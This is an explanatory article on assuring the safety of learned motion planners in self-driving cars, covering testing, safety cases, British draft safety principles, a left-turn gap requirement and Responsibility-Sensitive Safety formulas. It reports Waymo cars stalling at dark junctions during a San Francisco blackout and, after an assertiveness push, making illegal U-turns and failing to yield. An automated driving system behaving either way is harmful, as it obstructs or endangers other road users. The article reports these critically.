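# Safety assurance of learned motion planners for socially acceptable autonomous driving

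## What a learned planner does and what assurance must show

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving car that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It belongs to an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Engineers used to write planners mostly by hand, as rules and optimisation problems. A learned planner makes its choices mainly with a model trained on data or in simulation, and nobody has written down the rules it follows. Several companies now use learned planners to carry passengers on public roads.

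The planner has to avoid crashes. It also has to drive in a way that other road users can predict and that meets their reasonable expectations, without pressuring or obstructing them. This second requirement is called "socially acceptable driving", though papers also use "socially compliant" or "socially compatible". The two requirements can conflict. For example, a car that waits for an empty road before every turn will rarely hit anything, but it will hold up everybody behind it.

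### One left turn, from sensors to steering

A car is making an unprotected left turn in a country that drives on the right. The light is green but there is no arrow, so oncoming traffic has priority, and someone may be crossing the side street the car is about to enter. The robotaxi company Zoox (2026) divides its driving software into localization, perception, prediction, planning and control.

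Localization determines the car's position on a map, so that the stop line, lanes and crosswalk are in the right places. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. According to the *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) from Aurora, a self-driving truck company, cameras read the colour of the traffic light, radar works in rain and fog, and lidar measures distance with laser light. Aurora's long-range lidar also directly measures how fast an object is approaching, which is important for oncoming cars.

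Prediction assigns probabilities to what each road user might do next. For the oncoming car, these might be 80% for continuing straight and 20% for turning off before the junction. Zoox's system usually predicts about eight seconds ahead and recalculates every tenth of a second, according to the trade publication The Robot Report.

The planner receives the car's own position and speed, the map and route, the list of objects, and a weighted set of possible futures for each object. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes the required output as a sequence of waypoints with matching acceleration and steering commands. The review divides the job into route planning (turn left at this junction), behaviour planning (yield or go) and trajectory planning (the exact curve and speed).

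Suppose one oncoming car is 60 metres from the junction and a second is 180 metres away, both travelling at 15 metres per second. They will arrive after 4 and 12 seconds. If the turning car needs 5 seconds to clear their lane from a standstill, it will conflict with the first car if it goes now, but will have about 3 seconds to spare if it waits for that car to pass. With a waypoint every half second for eight seconds, the planner would return eight points close to the car's starting position, then eight that trace most of the turn. The initial eight-second forecast doesn't reach the second car's arrival. By the time the first car has passed, prediction has run about forty more times and the forecast does reach it.

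Control then works the steering, accelerator and brakes to keep the car on the planned path, while new plans keep replacing the old one.

An error early in this chain can cause errors later in it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, a 2025 filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes a fault in how Zoox vehicles responded to a car that edged out of a driveway and then stopped. At speeds over 40 mph, the Zoox software could confidently but wrongly predict that the other car would keep moving into its lane. The planner could then choose a path based on that prediction, leaving too little time to avoid a collision. A test that gave the planner correct predictions would have missed the fault.

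### The kinds of planner

A hand-written planner searches for a good path under conditions that engineers have stated explicitly. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus (2018), in *Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe three traditional methods: checking a fixed menu of manoeuvres for collisions, growing random trees of possible paths, and constrained optimisation. The optimisation that Hu and colleagues set out amounts, in slightly simpler notation, to

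$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ C_{\text{end}}(s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} C_t(s_t,a_t)\quad\text{such that}\quad s_{t+1}=g(s_t,a_t)\ \text{and}\ s_t\in S_{\text{free}}$$

with upper and lower limits on both variables. Here $s_t$ is the car's state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the control applied, $C_t$ is the cost of that step (for discomfort or delay, say), $C_{\text{end}}$ is the cost of the state in which the plan ends after $T$ steps, $g$ is the physics of the vehicle, and $S_{\text{free}}$ is the set of states that involve no collision. The requirement not to crash is a visible term in the problem, although it is only as good as the predictions that define the free space.

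An imitation-learned planner is trained on recordings of expert drivers until its paths lie close to theirs, so nobody has to specify how large a gap in traffic is large enough. However, *ReCogDrive* (2025), a paper on planner training, reports that such a planner can match expert paths closely and still frequently collide or leave the drivable area.

Reinforcement learning trains the planner on a score instead of human examples. The planner tries paths in a simulator, and training shifts it towards those that score well. In *ReCogDrive*, the simulator scores several paths for the same scene on collision avoidance, staying on the drivable surface and other measures. The training update depends on how each path scores relative to the others.

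Generative planners produce paths by sampling. The most common kind in current research, the diffusion planner, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. Sampling again can give a different path, so one model can represent both "go now" and "wait" without blending them into a hesitant roll into the junction. The term "generative" describes the form of the model, which engineers can train by imitation, by reinforcement learning or, as in *ReCogDrive*, by both.

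An end-to-end planner is a single network that maps camera images to a path or to steering commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so it can use driving errors to correct how the network processes images. The network need not produce an intermediate list of objects or predictions for an engineer to examine.

Mixed designs combine learning with explicit search or rules. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search to find a set of safe candidate paths and a learned scoring function to pick the most human-like one. Motional, which developed the design, has driven with it in simulation and on real roads.

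### What companies report using on the road

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a generative model that produces the car's path and a separate onboard validation layer that then verifies it. Waymo trains the planner partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where another model (the "Critic") grades the driving. It first trains large models, which cannot run in a car in real time, and then distils them by training smaller models to reproduce their behaviour.

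A runtime checker, such as that validation layer, inspects each planned path while the car drives and can reject or replace it. The fallback is the manoeuvre that follows a rejection, such as braking in the lane. Waymo states in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its checker tests paths against hard physical limits and traffic laws. That checker is also AI-based, so it needs safety evidence too. Zoox likewise reports an independent collision check on the path its main system plans.

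Tesla has gone furthest towards a single network. Tesla (2025) told investors that its approach uses only cameras and neural networks trained on data from customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, wrote in a post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that training runs through one network from the controls back to the sensors. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) adds that training includes a reinforcement learning stage, which was upgraded for version 14.3 of FSD (Supervised), the product that requires an attentive driver. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists unsupervised robotaxi service in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and service with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area.

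Aurora and Motional describe mixed or staged designs. Aurora encodes clear rules, such as stopping at red lights, as "invariants", and its system learns from expert drivers how to behave within those rules. Aurora's company post *AI Alignment* describes a planner that first proposes a broad set of behaviours and then ranks them. Motional has moved from a rule-based planner to a learned one that also generates and ranks candidates, using closed-loop training and reinforcement learning. When Motional published its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), its passenger service in Las Vegas was still supervised, and it planned to start driverless service later that year.

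These are companies' descriptions of their own products, written for investors and the public. They are decent evidence of what kind of planner is in the car, but weak evidence of how well it works. Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end network risks failures nobody can explain, whereas Elluswamy argues that joint training picks up judgments that are very hard to code, such as whether to steer round a puddle or whether an animal means to cross. Each argument favours the design of the company making it, and neither is supported by a trial of both designs on the same roads.

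### Tests that let the planner's choices matter

An open-loop test compares the planned path with a recorded human path, without letting the plan change what happens next. If the human took the first gap and the planner would have waited for the second, the test registers a large error even though waiting was safe. The test also cannot show what would happen three seconds after the planner makes a bad decision, because the recording continues as the human drove it.

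In a closed-loop test, the planner's choices move the car and so change what it meets next. The other road users can be replayed recordings or reactive agents, which are simulated road users that respond to the tested car. A replayed oncoming car will drive straight through a tested car that has turned across its path, or brake for one that is no longer there. A reactive oncoming car can slow down, swerve or continue without giving way.

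Companies use different terms for simulation tests. Waymo calls any replay in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car "open-loop", and reserves "closed-loop" for simulation in which traffic reacts. Motional uses both invented scenarios and "resimulation", which runs new software through an event logged on the road. Replay keeps the complexity of a real street, where hundreds of road users may interact, while invented scenarios can cover situations too rare or dangerous to stage. When simulated drivers react to the car, good performance is evidence only that the planner can handle those drivers. According to Hu and colleagues, differences between simulated and real road users' behaviour are one reason a planner can perform perfectly in simulation and then fail on the road.

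### What assurance has to establish

Assurance uses evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use matters as much as the evidence, because evidence from a motorway in Texas has little bearing on a left turn across a crowded crosswalk elsewhere. Companies define the use by the roads, speeds, weather and times in which the system is designed to drive, which standards call the operational design domain. Aurora expected its 2025 domain to cover public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph, by day and night, and its software blocks autonomous driving outside the domain.

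The argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its operating domain. It breaks one broad claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a person can check. For the left turn, the smaller claims might be that perception detects oncoming cars early enough at the permitted speeds, that the planner accepts only gaps with a sufficient margin, and that the checker catches the exceptions. The claims depend on how the system is used. While Aurora had people in the cab to supervise, its safety case included claims about hiring and training them. Without supervisors, those claims no longer apply, and claims about the software must cover the role the supervisors had.

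### Why learning makes this harder

A hand-written planner might contain the rule "turn only if the gap exceeds six seconds". A reviewer can find that line, ask whether six is enough, and test the car at 5.9 and 6.1. In a learned planner, the smallest acceptable gap results from the combined effect of a huge number of numerical weights. It may change with rain, the type of vehicle approaching, or a factor nobody thought to vary. Engineers can measure it only in the situations in which they run the planner. Hu and colleagues conclude that this opacity makes formal verification and debugging extremely difficult, and note that developers often confine learning to higher-level choices and keep a conventional method underneath as a safeguard.

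The contrast is easy to overstate, because a reviewer who can read the rules and see what the car will do still has to establish that the rules suffice. Schwarting and colleagues give the example of an illegally parked vehicle. Passing it may mean breaking a traffic rule, so someone has to decide which rules take priority. Nobody can write rules for every such case in advance, which is much of the reason companies turned to learning.

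Retraining a planner can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. This problem is milder in hand-written code, where an engineer who edits the rule for cyclists can usually trace which other parts of the program use it. Retraining on more examples of cyclists adjusts weights that also govern left turns, so the car may turn left differently afterwards. A distilled model may also behave differently from the original. Tesla has distilled the driving behaviour of its version 14 software into a build for cars with older computers and a different camera configuration. Tests of the original give some reason to expect similar behaviour from the copy, but the copy needs its own tests. Motional treats software updates as a trigger for reviewing its safety case, and tests each major release on 15 years' worth of simulated driving.

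Other road users react to what the car does. An oncoming driver may slow down because the car has crept forward, and a pedestrian may step out because it has stopped. Hand-written planners face this problem too, and most of the traditional methods that Schwarting and colleagues review treat the future paths of other road users as known. A learned planner can learn these interactions from data, but its own driving then shapes the data. Waymo reports that it trains on its fully autonomous mileage, which now far exceeds its manually driven mileage. The other drivers in those records were already responding to a Waymo car. They may respond differently to a new version that drives more assertively, which would make the old records a poorer guide to their behavior.

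Somebody first has to decide what counts as acceptable driving at a junction like this one, then express as much of that as possible in formulas a computer can check, and find ways to measure consideration for the people nearby. Training the planner and building the runtime checker that guards it both depend on this standard. Benchmarks and deliberate searches for rare failures supply evidence before deployment, and the safety case organizes that evidence for the people who must approve the system. Once the cars are on the road, analysts can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Every new software version, including any retrained planner, must pass a set of checks called a release gate before it reaches the fleet.

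## Deciding what counts as acceptable driving around others

Testing how a planner treats other road users first requires a definition of acceptable driving. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, build their definition on a 2019 paper by Schwarting and colleagues that applied social value orientation (how much weight a driver gives to other people's outcomes) to driving. Like the definition given earlier, theirs combines predictability with other road users' expectations. It applies where interests conflict, as at merges, roundabouts and unprotected left turns. The expectations include local driving culture, informal cues, and written and unwritten rules.

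The definition mixes four things, and the left turn shows how they come apart.

- Predictability means that other people can tell what the car will do next. A car that signals, waits and then turns in one movement is predictable, but so is a car that always cuts in.
- Formal rules give oncoming traffic priority at a green light without an arrow.
- Informal norms fill in what the law leaves open, such as how far into the junction to wait, and sometimes contradict it.
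- Courtesy means giving up something the car is entitled to, for example by stopping to let another driver out of a side street. It can spoil predictability, because the drivers behind had no reason to expect a stop.

A planner can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a requirement for "socially compliant" driving gives a tester nothing definite to check. The definition also includes expectations whether or not they are reasonable. If most drivers at a junction expect each other to roll through the stop sign, a car that stops fully violates a social expectation. Requiring the car to meet only reasonable expectations avoids that result, but then somebody has to decide which expectations are reasonable.

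### Too passive and too assertive

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. At about 5 p.m. these requests began to rise far above their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service just before 6 p.m.

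The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them, nearly two per car. Over 96% ended with the car driving on autonomously, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car manually. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion and other people's erratic driving, so it is not the number of cars stuck at dark signals.

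The 96% figure shows that most of the cars recovered, but it is much weaker evidence that they drove acceptably, because every stop it counts had already lasted at least two minutes. Any single request for confirmation looks careful. The trouble came from a large fleet sending requests to the same pool of assistants at once. Individual human drivers don't fail in this way. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer.

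Less than three weeks before the outage, Waymo's cars had drawn the opposite complaint. The Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, on the company's effort to make the cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said the change was needed because passive cars disrupt traffic and Waymo could not otherwise expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

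Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo after watching it make an illegal U-turn. Observers also described a Waymo that, at a four-way stop, went at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian reported that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front. One resident relayed a friend's account of a rolling stop, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents.

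These are anecdotes, and police witnessed only the U-turn. They show that such things happened, but not how often or whether the push for assertiveness caused them. One frequent passenger, who had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck behind double-parked cars, welcomed the change.

Together with the outage, the reports are evidence against treating caution as a single setting for the whole car. The same fleet could be too quick at a crosswalk and too slow at a dark traffic light in the same month. A useful requirement therefore has to set both a minimum and a maximum level of caution for each kind of situation.

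### The British standard

Great Britain is trying to write its standard in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport will decide whether a self-driving vehicle can travel safely and legally enough to be allowed on the road. A statement of safety principles will guide that decision and a yearly assessment of the fleet. The Department for Transport (2026) published a draft of the statement for consultation on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles*. The draft sets the minimum at the level of "careful and competent" human drivers, a phrase that also appears in a draft UN regulation.

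A careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless that day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such people drive 10% of all miles and crash at five times the rate of careful drivers. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 times the careful drivers' rate, so a car that only matched the average would crash 40% more often than a careful driver.

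The two standards also require different evidence. "As safe as the average driver" refers to crash rates, which take a great many miles to measure. The department considered and rejected a numerical target. British deployments will be too small for statistically significant results in the short to medium term, crash risk varies between kinds of road, and some police forces have had problems with their collision data. Crash figures also become available too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. "Careful and competent" describes behaviour, which assessors can examine in simulation, on a track and on the road before release. Two British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use for human candidates. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an approach to automated lane-keeping that defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter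 training as a driving examiner.

The weak point is the department's inference that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This may well hold for ordinary driving, but it is less obvious for failures that many cars share at once, as happened in San Francisco, or for mistakes that no human examiner would think to look for.

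When the previous government proposed the competent-and-careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one. In last year's call for evidence, companies objected that nobody has defined a higher standard or can measure one. The department expects that a higher standard would delay deployment and its safety benefits.

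The draft has ten principles. Five mainly concern the car's own competence: it should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, respond to hazards early, adapt to the road and weather, and operate only within the limits of its design. The other five bear more directly on the people around it:

- Principle 5 covers predictability: the car should behave in ways that others understand, and signal its intentions clearly.
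- Principle 6 covers the distribution of risk. The car should improve road safety for everybody, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any one group.
- Principle 7 requires safe interaction with all road users, which includes being considerate around those most at risk, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people.
- Principle 8 covers emergency services, including how the car responds to their instructions.
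- Principle 10 requires designers to take account of the territory. Any human driving data used for comparison should come from similar places, and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

None of the ten mentions holding up other traffic. Assessors who wanted to fail a car for hesitating too much would have to rely on the Highway Code or a broad reading of "careful and competent". One respondent to the call for evidence objected to a higher standard because over-cautious cars could provoke human drivers into aggression.

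The department left out explainability, cyber resilience, passengers' safety and wellbeing, software updates, and cooperation with incident investigations, which it wants other parts of the regulatory system to handle. The absence of explainability matters most for a learned planner, because an assessor applying these principles would judge what the car does at a junction without necessarily learning why.

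The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). A day later, the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supports the draft as a foundation but calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. That criticism seems right, because although "considerate" is a fair word for how a car should pass a cyclist, an engineer can't work out from it how much room to leave.

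MPs debated driverless vehicle regulation on 25 November. Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the transport minister, Justin Madders, confirmed that regulators will keep monitoring the vehicles once they are in use. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the principles, then still in draft, had no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. A ministerial letter from June, summarised in the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full regulatory framework.

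### Who decides

Waymo chose a more assertive driving style for its cars in San Francisco and introduced it through software. At the time, California police could not cite a car without a driver, although the law was about to change. A pedestrian at a crosswalk worked out for himself that the cars' programming had changed.

The British process is more public. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the Act requires the government to consult organisations representing road users, road safety groups and self-driving vehicle businesses. A national minister still makes the final decision. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examined who decides whether self-driving services may run in the capital and discussed criteria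 for consent, including road danger, congestion and emergency services. The transport writer and long-standing sceptic Christian Wolmar, in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), welcomed the committee's call for more local accountability. He had recently overtaken a test car stuck in a one-way street, apparently because it could not tell whether a parking car was in its way.

Members of the public have had some say through six workshops that the department commissioned in three locations. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, credits the workshops to DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than the average driver. Many also found the phrase ambiguous. Participants explained it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards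 and choosing a speed to suit the conditions, and seldom mentioned statistics.

People's views of acceptable driving can depend on whether they imagine being a pedestrian or a passenger. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked 116 people in the US and Canada about a self-driving golf cart moving through a crowd. When the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian, participants who imagined being the pedestrian mostly chose to step aside, while those who imagined riding in the cart mostly thought it should stay back. Many of those who stepped aside explained that a cart behind them would make them anxious or might hit them. The participants were reacting to sketches of a golf cart in a shopping mall, so the findings may not apply to cars at junctions. Still, they are a reason to be careful about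 inferring acceptance from behaviour, because a pedestrian who gives way to a car may simply be afraid of it.

### What drivers do and what they ought to do

Experts mostly agree that current autonomous cars fit in poorly with other road users. Dong and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who named excessive caution, difficulty with cues such as a waving hand, and an inability to adapt to the norms of different countries. In a separate survey, 90 experts from 29 countries rated anticipating other people's actions as the most important of nine capabilities, at 6.29 out of 7, and judged social and cultural alignment the hardest of six capabilities to model mathematically. Most respondents came from Europe and China, and only one came from the United States, where much of the driverless service described so far operates.

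In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts to predict what an automated car will do behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Experts who predicted that the car *will* stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several experts also said, without being asked, what the car *should* do, and most of them favoured overtaking. They argued that a long queue creates its own risks and that a car close behind may distress the cyclist. The only expert who said outright that the car should keep following was also the only one with a background in the legal aspects of automated vehicles.

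The answer also depended on the country. One expert said that UK law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph in such a case, which would partly remove the conflict between law and common sense there. Another thought that cyclists in the Netherlands and the United States behave differently at pedestrian crossings because of local habit, not because they disagree about avoiding harm. These are experts' impressions, and neither study measured how people drive in different countries.

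One argument for copying local drivers is that people predict a car's behavior from their experience of other cars, so a car that follows every rule to the letter may surprise them, and surprises cause crashes. Imitation learning copies drivers by default, but recordings of ordinary driving include speeding and rolling stops along with the behavior worth learning. A human who rolls through a stop sign has at least looked first. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she makes rolling stops when it is safe, but doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk.

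Principle 10 of the British draft is a compromise that compares the car only with unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers. This removes the worst habits but may also remove some useful ones. For example, a driver who crosses a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck is technically breaking the rules, but Ludwick cited this as a case where two rules conflict and the car should go round.

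One expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues wanted cars to obey the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore them, but also to match the speed of surrounding traffic, above the limit if necessary, when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. These views are consistent if the decision to break a rule depends on risk rather than local custom, which seems the most defensible position. Local custom can settle choices that the law leaves open, such as where to wait in a junction. But a departure from the law needs a safety or obstruction reason that someone has written down and approved beforehand, because a planner that learns exceptions from examples may extend them to cases nobody approved.

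### A requirement for one left turn

The requirement below uses illustrative numbers and applies to the left turn described earlier, on a dry road with a clear view. The turn takes 5 seconds, and oncoming cars travel at 15 metres per second.

| Time until the next oncoming car arrives | Distance at 15 m/s | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 seconds | Under 105 m | Wait |
| 7 to 10 seconds | 105 to 150 m | Either go or wait |
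| Over 10 seconds | Over 150 m | Start turning within 2 seconds, if the crosswalk is clear |

The first row sets the lower limit on caution. It adds a 2-second margin to the 5 seconds the turn takes, so that the oncoming driver never has to brake. The last row sets the upper limit, beyond which waiting becomes obstruction. In every row, the car must wait if a person is on the crosswalk or about to step onto it.

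In the earlier example, the second oncoming car is 8 seconds away once the first has passed, so going and waiting are both acceptable. The middle band allows for differences in driving style and keeps the planner from failing a test over a fraction of a second. If a regulator raised the lower limit above 10 seconds for extra safety, some gaps would require the car both to wait and to go, and no planner could comply.

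The lower limit follows from the right of way, the time the turn takes and a chosen margin. Local drivers' willingness to take smaller gaps is no reason to reduce it. The upper limit depends on what people behind the car can fairly expect, so it makes sense to set it by measuring which gaps careful drivers accept at similar junctions.

Informal signals need their own rule. If an oncoming driver flashes the headlights, the autonomous car should keep waiting until the other car has stopped, since a flash can mean "go ahead" or "watch out".

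A planner could meet the table's requirements and still be a nuisance. If it declined every 8-second gap on a busy road, it might wait through the whole green light without breaking a rule. Detecting this requires a limit measured over many turns, for example that the car's median wait must not exceed one and a half times that of careful drivers at the same junction. The measured wait must include time spent waiting for a remote assistant. A car that stands in the junction for two minutes during such a wait, as many did in San Francisco, refuses no gaps, so a log of refused gaps would not show the delay.

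## Writing safe distances and traffic rules as checkable formulas

The table of gaps for the left turn applies only to one junction, one speed and a dry road. A planner must handle many combinations of speed, distance and layout, so engineers write formulas that calculate a limit for each. These formulas require only the car's path and the movements of nearby road users, so they work equally well for hand-written and learned planners. They are particularly important for learned planners because, according to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test of how well planners obey road signs, the training objectives of such planners do not explicitly include traffic regulations.

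### A minimum following distance

The best-known formula comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of definitions that fix how much room a car must leave and who is to blame for a crash. They concede that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a busy motorway, a car may be surrounded by other vehicles and unable to stop one of them from hitting it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and leaves enough room for reasonable mistakes by others.

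They also wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They estimated that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

RSS is an interpretation of the "duty of care", the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

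For the car in front, the worst case is that it brakes hard while the car behind is still speeding up. In slightly simpler notation than the original, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than $a$ during that time and then brakes at no less than $b_r$. The front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

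Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 1 second to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it covers 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the minimum gap falls to 40.6 metres.

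In RSS, a situation is "dangerous" when the gap is below this minimum. The rear car must then make a "proper response", which means accelerating by no more than $a$ during the response time and then braking by at least $b_r$ until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents a rear-end crash is by induction. A car that starts from a safe gap and responds properly reaches either another safe gap or a standstill without a collision, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for following distance with KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems.

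Similar definitions cover sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians. If every road user kept to them, and the assumptions behind them held, there would provably be no crashes. The proof covers only planning, so a car that overestimates the gap by 10 metres may not brake when it needs to.

### How the parameters decide the result

The proof holds for any parameter values, so it doesn't help in choosing them. The choice matters a great deal, as these results for two cars at 20 m/s show.

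| Assumptions | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 62.6 m | 3.1 |
| Same, but rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 40.6 m | 2.0 |
| Same as the first row, but response time is 0.5 s | 43.2 m | 2.2 |
| Same as the first row, but no acceleration during the response | 45.0 m | 2.3 |
| Same as the first row, but front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 67.6 m | 3.4 |
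| Same as the first row, but front car can stop instantly | 87.6 m | 4.4 |

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a similar formula with a response time of 0.75 seconds, no acceleration during the response, braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 7 m/s² for the front car, and a 2-metre gap at a standstill. The resulting safe distance is 38.4 metres, so a car following at 50 metres would pass this check but fail the one in the first row.

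Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the front car can brake very hard covers more of the cars on the road but makes the rear car extremely defensive. At the limit, the rear car must treat every car ahead as though it were standing still, which would prevent a normal flow of traffic. The researchers want regulators to set the assumed values, and accept that these can differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads.

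*VLM-CASE* (2026) automatically adjusts the safe-distance formula to the conditions. It limits the rear car's assumed braking to $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the road and $g$ is gravitational acceleration, and adds extra distance when the view ahead is poor. With friction of 0.4, a plausible value for a slippery wet road, the car can brake at no more than 3.9 m/s². A car that needed 40.6 metres in the dry would need 63.9 metres. This is better than using one fixed distance for all weather, but the calculated distance is only as reliable as the system's estimate of the road surface.

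### Safe gaps in ordinary traffic

The British Highway Code advises drivers to leave a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. Drivers leave less in dense traffic. A busy motorway lane can carry about 2,000 cars an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. At 20 m/s, their front bumpers are 36 metres apart, which leaves a gap of about 31 metres if each car is 5 metres long.

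The 62.6-metre gap is twice as long. If every driver kept it, the lane would carry about 1,065 cars an hour at that speed, compared with about 1,580 for the 40.6-metre gap. Worst-case assumptions can cut a lane's capacity by nearly half, though they need not stop traffic altogether.

A single cautious car among human drivers has a different problem, because other cars can move into its gap. If one moves into the middle of a 62.6-metre gap, it has 28.8 metres in front of it and 28.8 behind. Those are close to ordinary gaps for dense traffic, so the driver changing lanes has little reason to think the move rude or risky. But RSS treats it as a reckless cut-in, because the remaining gap is too short under either braking assumption. The cautious car must then drop back to restore its gap, which takes about 17 seconds at 2 m/s below the speed of traffic and holds up everybody behind. Another driver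 may then move into the restored gap.

How large this effect is on real roads depends on how often drivers take such gaps, which the formula cannot predict. Still, a larger gap isn't automatically safer, because each cut-in creates a short gap that the formula was meant to prevent. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the long distances mainly to the response time, during which the car may keep accelerating, and to the weak braking assumed afterwards. Developers can justify a shorter gap by building a car that reacts faster and brakes harder, and demonstrating that it does. *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2024) instead relaxes the RSS requirements when the car has better information, for example from keeping track of stretches of road that were visible a moment ago.

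### A blameless car can still crash

If the front car hits an obstacle, it may stop faster than the formula assumes, and the car behind may then run into it despite having kept the required gap. This limit is more uncomfortable when pedestrians are involved. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. Under their rules, the car may continue at normal speed and is not responsible for a collision if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. Many careful drivers would slow down anyway if the pedestrian were a small child.

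RSS narrows this gap by requiring the car to avoid a crash caused by another road user's improper behavior if it can do so without endangering anyone else. But if the planner has kept the car's speed up because the car would not be at fault, the car may no longer be able to avoid the crash.

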